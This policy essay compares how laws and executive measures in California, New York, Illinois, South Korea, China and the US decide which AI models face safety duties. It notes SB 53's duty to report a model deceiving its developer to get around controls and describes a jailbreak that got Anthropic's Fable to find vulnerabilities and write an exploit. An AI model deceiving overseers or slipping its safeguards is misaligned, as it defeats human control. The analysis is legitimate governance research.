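A thousand H100 chips could do this in just over half an hour at 40% of peak speed. Generating text usually uses the chips less efficiently, but even at 4% of peak speed it would take less than six hours. The cost argument is therefore weak for the dangers these laws address.

The best general defence of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is only a first filter. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of SB 1047's sponsors at Wiener's meeting, said that companies would test for a narrow set of extreme risks and that their further duties would be proportional to what they found. The developer of a large but harmless model would therefore waste some effort on testing. This answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover too much, but not the complaint that they cover too little. California's legislature later conceded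 in SB 53, the law that succeeded SB 1047, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Regulating by the size of the developer

A law can also attach duties to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. This spending appears in the company's accounts and does not depend on how the company divides its compute between training and answering queries. A company also cannot escape the trigger by splitting its work among many smaller models. Much of what a regulator cares about, such as security against theft, is also a property of the company.

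Revenue is even easier to check, but it shows whether a company can afford to comply, which is one reason REACH starts with tonnage. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors could build the world's most capable model with no revenue, and a supermarket chain with huge revenue may never train a model.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (such as compute), the model's test results, and the model's impact (such as its number of users). They thought general measures of a company's size were mostly a bad choice. They found compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it worked better for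 most purposes alongside other measures. They considered risk evaluations and evidence of impact promising for safety rules, though both still had practical problems.

The experts also advised legislators to decide what a law was for before choosing its threshold, and to allow the metric to be replaced as well as the number. On this view, the best trigger depends on the law's purpose, so a law that only requires companies to publish information can use a cruder trigger than one that bans products.

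### What SB 53 requires when a model crosses a threshold

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. A *frontier model* is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. The revenue condition divides developers that the law already covers:

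- A startup with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- A company with $2 billion in revenue and the same model must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it.
- A company with $2 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties.

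The main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies mitigations based on the results. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

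Suppose a company decides that a model crosses its threshold if it lets half of a group of novices complete the main steps in making a known pathogen. The company promises in its framework not to release such a model until outside experts have tried and failed to get that help from it. If tests show that a new model has crossed the threshold, SB 53 does not itself require a delay, but the company must comply with its framework, so it may not release the model until the experts have failed. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and the results. For a violation, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties.

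If the company's framework had called only for executives to review the results, the law would require only that review. The company could also amend the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, without breaking the law.

SB 53's evaluation-based action trigger is therefore unusual because the company decides where to set it and what follows, while the state makes it binding. The EU's code of practice is stricter because it requires measurable tiers and lets a regulator question them. SB 1047 was also stricter, since it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the company had promised.

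The California legislature found that the major developers had already made the frameworks "an industry best practice", and that the law was needed because not all developers reported consistently. This finding is the best evidence in any of these laws that the action trigger came from the frontier safety policies. The list of sponsors supports the same conclusion. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on laws about severe AI risks. Anthropic also supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

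A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exception makes sense because developers that tested more thoroughly would otherwise have more to report.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler gave almost the same reasons for preferring compute. Developers could hardly use a capability evaluation to settle coverage before training, so the department is unlikely to recommend one as the test. Unlike the state agency in SB 1047,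 the department cannot change the compute threshold itself.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would have excluded the 32-billion-parameter model above, whose extra training would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

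The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. She said the law built on California's framework.

Illinois adopted the same model in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The table compares the laws.

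| | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Money | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | No duty to set them | The developer | The developer | The developer |
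| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

In Illinois, as in California, the company chooses the consequences of crossing a capability threshold. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, repeats California's words about thresholds and mitigations almost exactly. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

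The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and therefore with its own framework. An audit should reveal if a company found that a model had crossed a threshold but left out the promised safeguards. However, the auditor does not have to decide whether the threshold was low enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

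These laws should not be counted as three independent decisions in favour of compute, because states copied the number in Biden's order. The California Senate's analysis of SB 1047 noted that the bill used the same number as the order, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the same source. The copying continued even though the order had lost its legal force by the time any of the three laws passed. The shared wording on capability thresholds also came from a single law, SB 53, which took it from the companies' policies.

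### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would bring the same threshold of 10^26 operations back to the federal level. It would also add tiers based on spending, so a developer's duties would depend on its budget as well as its models. These tiers would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which can avoid the heavier duties in the state laws.

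The bill would also allow emergency orders on a finding that a catastrophic risk is imminent. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power. The action trigger for these orders is a judgement of risk rather than a capability threshold, because the finding could rest on a theft of model weights or an attack already under way as well as on test results. Congress has not enacted the bill, so for now the only duties in American law tied to 10^26 operations come from the states.

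## South Korea and China

South Korea also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the ministry that chose the number said it had looked at foreign laws first. China's rules for chatbots require a provider to test its model before offering it to the public, and a national standard sets the pass marks. The rules contain no compute threshold. No AI safety researcher is known to have drafted either country's rules, so both could help test the claim about where these triggers originated. But Korean officials already knew the safety community's ideas well when they wrote their rules.

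### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US International Trade Administration guide for exporters. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists three areas the law covers: "high-impact" AI, which the law identifies mainly by its use; generative AI, whose providers must tell users they are dealing with AI; and "high-performance" AI. Officials said no other country had written safety duties for frontier models into law. This is true of countries, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

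The Act uses training compute to determine which systems are high-performance and leaves the threshold to the decree. Article 32 requires the operator of such a system to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not specify what result should delay a release, so this is a duty to assess risk, not an evaluation-based action trigger. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a medical system built on a very large model could be both high-performance and high-impact. It would then have two sets of duties.

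The penalties are small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for offences such as ignoring an order to correct a violation. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Why the ministry chose 10^26

The ministry gave its reasons in a press release of November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had considered "overseas regulatory trends", giving the American figure of 10^26 as its example, and advances in AI technology. An attachment also cites California's SB 53, at 10^26, and the EU AI Act, at 10^25. The release does not estimate what a model above either threshold might be able to do. (An unofficial English translation mistakenly gives the figure as operations per second.)

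The number was apparently already in the draft that the ministry released on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. If so, the ministry's model was probably Biden's order, which had lost its force that January. Whether the source was the order or SB 53, South Korea copied the number, so its threshold is very weak evidence of what Korean officials would have devised on their own.

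The ministry had to choose between two foreign compute thresholds and took the one that covers fewer models. It said it had concentrated on promoting the industry and kept regulation to the necessary minimum, which is enough to explain the choice.

The decree also adds conditions based on technical progress and the level of risk, which lawyers have read differently. The ministry wrote of adding risk factors "even when" a system meets the compute threshold. On that reading, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could still escape the duties if it posed little risk. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a note on the drafts by the law firm Baker Botts, describes systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. On that reading, the law could also cover a model below 10^26 if it were designated, much as the European Commission can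 designate models below the EU's threshold. The ministry's wording favours the first, narrower reading. On either reading, risk affects which models the law covers, but the ministry named no test or score for measuring it.

Elsewhere in the draft decree, officials also used numerical measures that companies can look up but that are unrelated to danger. A company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it has annual sales of 1 trillion won, sales of AI services of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country.

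### What Korean officials knew about capability thresholds

The South Korean government co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also signed a ministerial statement there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts that statement among the first steps towards thresholds for intolerable risk. Naver, which signed the commitments, later published a frontier safety policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists that policy with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

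South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which is part of a government-funded research institute and has its own article in the Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서* is a Korean translation and explanation of the EU's code of practice by the AI Safety Institute's staff (Choi, Song and colleagues), so the government had the code's capability-based risk tiers available in Korean.

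The ministry still set a compute threshold and no capability threshold. This is weak evidence that its policy tradition shaped the choice, because the Act had already prescribed compute, the ministry was following foreign numbers, and it wanted light regulation. ITIF, an American think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, called the compute threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and asked for oversight based on performance. That demand came from outside the AI safety community, although ITIF was not asking for tests of whether a model could help make weapons.

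### China's test before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider needs a security assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning it could influence what large numbers of people think or help bring them together to act. This trigger depends on the service's possible effect on the public, whatever the model's size, and does not cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research. It came from 2018 rules that required similar assessments of blogs, forums, chat groups and live-streaming sites.

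The Measures did not specify what the assessment had to show. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the details in a first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published on 11 October 2023, and a final technical document the following February. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its GB/T code marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services, which the authorities use to decide what may launch.

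The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. A provider needs three sets of questions to test the model:

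| What the test checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

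The main bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first seventeen risks and 20 on each of the others:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 850 + 280 = 1,130

The provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes, and must update all three banks at least once a month.

Take a company that wants to launch a chatbot for the Chinese public:

1. Before it collects training data from a website, it checks a sample, and it must avoid the site if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the data.
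2. It filters all the data. People then inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
3. It trains the model and runs the three tests. People accept 912 of 1,000 answers and the software accepts 934, so the model passes the first test. It refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96.7%, and passes the second.
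4. It also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, and fails the third test. One failure makes the model's output non-compliant, so the company retrains the model and tests it again.
5. Once the model passes, the company submits the assessment with its filing. It must assess the model again after any important update.

The third test stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the chatbot has to discuss them acceptably.

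These tests are an evaluation-based trigger because a bad result keeps a provider out of the market. They differ from tests for dangerous capabilities mainly in how they treat refusals. Anthropic's first policy disregarded refusals, whereas the Chinese tests check whether they work. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen would do well on the Chinese tests if it reliably refused to, and so would a model with no knowledge of biology.

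The pass marks would also make little sense for weapons. The authorities may be able to tolerate one politically unacceptable chatbot answer in ten, but one useful answer in ten about making a pathogen would be a disaster. The 90% pass mark is also an average across all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25, and a model could get all of them wrong and still score 97.5%. If the 500 questions a model should refuse include the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample, which also passes.

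Providers write the test questions, so they could get a good score by writing easy ones. The companies' frontier safety policies have much the same weakness. However, regulators and outside assessors are also to use the standard's methods as a reference, and they need not accept the provider's questions.

### Whether the Chinese tests were an independent invention

The Interim Measures came two months before Anthropic's first policy. The draft standard came 22 days after it, which left very little time to adapt the policy into a Chinese standard. By then it was widely known that developers tested chatbots with provocative questions, so Chinese officials did not work in isolation. But nothing in the list of risks resembles the self-copying that ARC Evals looked for. The list looks like the work of internet censors and consumer regulators supervising a new kind of publisher.

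The 2025 standard lists its drafters, which include the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation with the closest ties to the international safety community, is not among them. One drafting body, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, is closely connected to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI may have had indirect contact with the drafting of the final version through these links, but by then the Chinese approach was already more than a year old.

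China's testing rules are the best evidence so far against the broad form of the origin claim. Chinese regulators, with no known advisers from the AI safety community, required AI models to pass tests before release and published pass marks before any Western government did. They drew on the control of online speech, a tradition the original explanation doesn't include. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that the AI safety community was responsible for triggers based on *dangerous capabilities*. Chinese officials tested for the harms they already feared, which in 2023 mostly concerned what a chatbot might say.

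### The frontier-risk frameworks

Chinese documents that do use capability thresholds have a different origin. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper that informed the Shanghai AI Laboratory's later work, proposed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" to warn that a model was approaching one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. The paper says the yellow line is meant to complement and extend safety policies such as Anthropic's, which is direct evidence of their influence.

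The state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI published a full Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first results that month, covering seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory updated its testing in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026), and a second version of the framework followed.

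Concordia AI then wrote a companion for models whose weights anyone can download, together with the developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, it restricts or delays access, for example by letting vetted researchers use the model first.
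- In the red zone, where a model has crossed a red line, it suspends the release.

The framework calls for developers to test what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model after removing its safeguards. Because nobody can recall published weights, it sets a lower threshold for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. Developers must weigh the model's abilities against who could misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm, but the framework gives no score. This leaves a company under commercial pressure wide discretion to judge its own model acceptable.

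Brian Tse, the lead author, founded Concordia AI and was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. FAR.AI, an American safety research group, co-hosted one of the workshops behind the framework. The framework therefore came from the safety community as well as Chinese industry, which supports the narrower origin claim.

Z.AI applied this approach in August 2026, when it held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that selected security partners tested the model first and that the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. They do not say that a particular score caused the delay. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had yet fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

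Chinese regulators have since taken up some of the same dangers. In September 2025, TC260 and the computer emergency team issued a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The non-binding framework discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that a third version followed a year later, and that the regulator had by then warned about loss of control and AI-assisted biology. These steps are weak evidence that Chinese regulators developed the ideas independently, because Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning who warns of catastrophic risks, had met Chinese officials in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines at the same time.

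China's binding rules have changed less. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still focused mainly on content that summer. To launch a public chatbot in China, a provider has to pass tests of what the chatbot says, but the thresholds for helping with weapons or escaping control remain voluntary.

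## The US security measures of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump, who had revoked President Biden's main AI order, signed an executive order that lets the government review an AI model because of its ability to attack computers, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Ten days later the Commerce Department, which under Biden had tried to control model weights by counting training operations, used an export-control letter to restrict two Anthropic models. No public account of that decision mentions compute. It is harder to say whether American officials arrived independently at acting on AI models without a compute metric.

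### What changed Washington's mind

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anybody with such a model can repair the flaws it finds or exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

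The administration had until then shown little interest in safety reviews. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office had just held two meetings with industry about the dangers of models such as Mythos. Officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. Security agencies acting alone might well have started with the products that governments buy. Within a month, the plan covered commercial models in general.

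Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 20 May a draft order had one section on cybersecurity and another on "covered frontier models", and that the administration was divided over the drafting. Trump then called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Anthropic was also involved. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, says the company had worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the order's approach. Those contacts therefore began around 21 April, six weeks before the signing, and included the White House cyber office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies. As with Biden's order, this shows contact but not who wrote which clause.

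### Designation, access and partners

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a review system. The Pentagon was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. The system has three parts:

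1. *Designation.* The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets it.
2. *Access.* The developer of a covered model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
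3. *Partners.* The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can protect themselves.

The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model has reached it, or does both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets the phrase as covering the decision on each model, and expects the process to be a classified intelligence function with no public rulemaking.

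| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brought a model under review | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Who could set the threshold | Commerce Secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the developer did | Had to report plans, security and test results | May offer early access |

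The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report under Biden's order, even if the model was useless for hacking. Trump's 2026 order would not cover that model, but it could cover one trained with a tenth of the compute if it were good enough at breaking into networks. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was poor at cyberattacks, would fall outside the 2026 order.

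The order's 30-day limit is counted back from the model's release to the other partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the government takes its 30 days and the partners then have the model for two months, the public waits three months.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Crossing the threshold therefore places no obligation on a developer. The order has an evaluation-based coverage trigger for a voluntary programme but no action trigger, because no test result delays a release. The bar on licensing applies only to section 3 and does not affect the powers that Congress has given the executive branch in other laws, including export control.

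### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline but gave no details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that industry had commented on a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text, so companies had since relied largely on memory. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so the administration chose to keep the rest private.

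Public details of the framework come from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employee access is limited, apparently even for the developer's own staff. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they asked for models as close to release as possible. In mid-August the White House was still deciding what NIST, the federal standards agency, would do in these evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

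If these reports are accurate, the definition is much vaguer than the threshold that the order called for. The phrase "state of the art" resembles the standard in the White House commitments of July 2023, which applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The NSA may have precise scores behind this definition, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework relies in practice on a capability threshold or on officials' judgement.

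The exclusion of open models is also hard to justify on security grounds. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The AI Diffusion rule also exempted published weights, because no licence can recall them. But this is a reason to review an open model before its release, when the developer can still withhold it.

The exclusion of open models makes more sense given the limits of a voluntary scheme. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Not all American developers of open models welcome the exemption. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models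 that appear to have government approval.

### Objections to a hidden threshold

De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review, and that they need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. She accepts that officials must keep some technical details secret, but proposes that they publish a compute or capability threshold and keep the tests classified, as with export controls on computers. She also asks for a right of appeal and for models to be released by default when the review period expires.

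Critics with different politics have objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the administration's reason for the secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment, or something else.

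The government has said little in response. In September a White House official said only that work with industry on implementing the framework was continuing. The closest thing to a defence comes from a Semafor columnist, who thinks the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, both offensive and defensive, and that any government would want to keep that private.

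The order partly addresses the planning problem, because a developer can ask during training whether its model will be covered. Secret tests also have one advantage, since developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. Neither point helps a developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake. The developer could decline to take part, because the scheme is voluntary, but few companies would be comfortable doing so after what happened to Anthropic in June.

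OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review process "productive", according to CBS News. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no threshold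 to determine whom it covers.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. The main events, as Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe them, were these:

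- **11 June:** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards.
- **12 June:** At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Hours of talks failed. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.
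- **26 June:** A second letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military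 intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter's restrictions extended well beyond those countries. Anthropic needed an individual licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person lived in Canada or worked for Anthropic in California. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

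Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the code. Fable users receive answers but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might cite the risk of distillation by foreign developers. The essay calls this argument doubtful, because people can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary program, yet the export rules do not treat supplying a program as supplying its source code. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

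### What triggered the order

The letter of 12 June gave no reason for the restrictions, so the trigger has to be inferred from what officials and Anthropic said around that time. Compute is the easiest candidate to rule out, because the government had withdrawn the AI Diffusion rule and neither side has suggested that a compute figure played a part.

There is more support for tested capability as the trigger. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This sounds like a capability threshold, but the government published no score or test. A bar named after one product also resembles the 2022 chip rule, whose limits matched Nvidia's A100.

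Capability alone also does not explain the timing. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before launch and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected to the release. Nothing suggests that the model became more capable between 9 and 12 June, but officials heard about the jailbreak during that time. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, previously the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly when he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

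The jailbreak cannot be the whole explanation either. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it shared the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. If such results were enough to trigger restrictions, the government would have had to restrict most of the industry.

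The most plausible reading, which combines the two, is that officials already regarded the underlying model as uniquely dangerous and the Amazon report persuaded them that Fable's safeguards might not contain it. On this reading, the immediate trigger was an outside company's test, which the safeguards failed, rather than an incident in the ordinary sense. Nobody has reported an attack that used the method.

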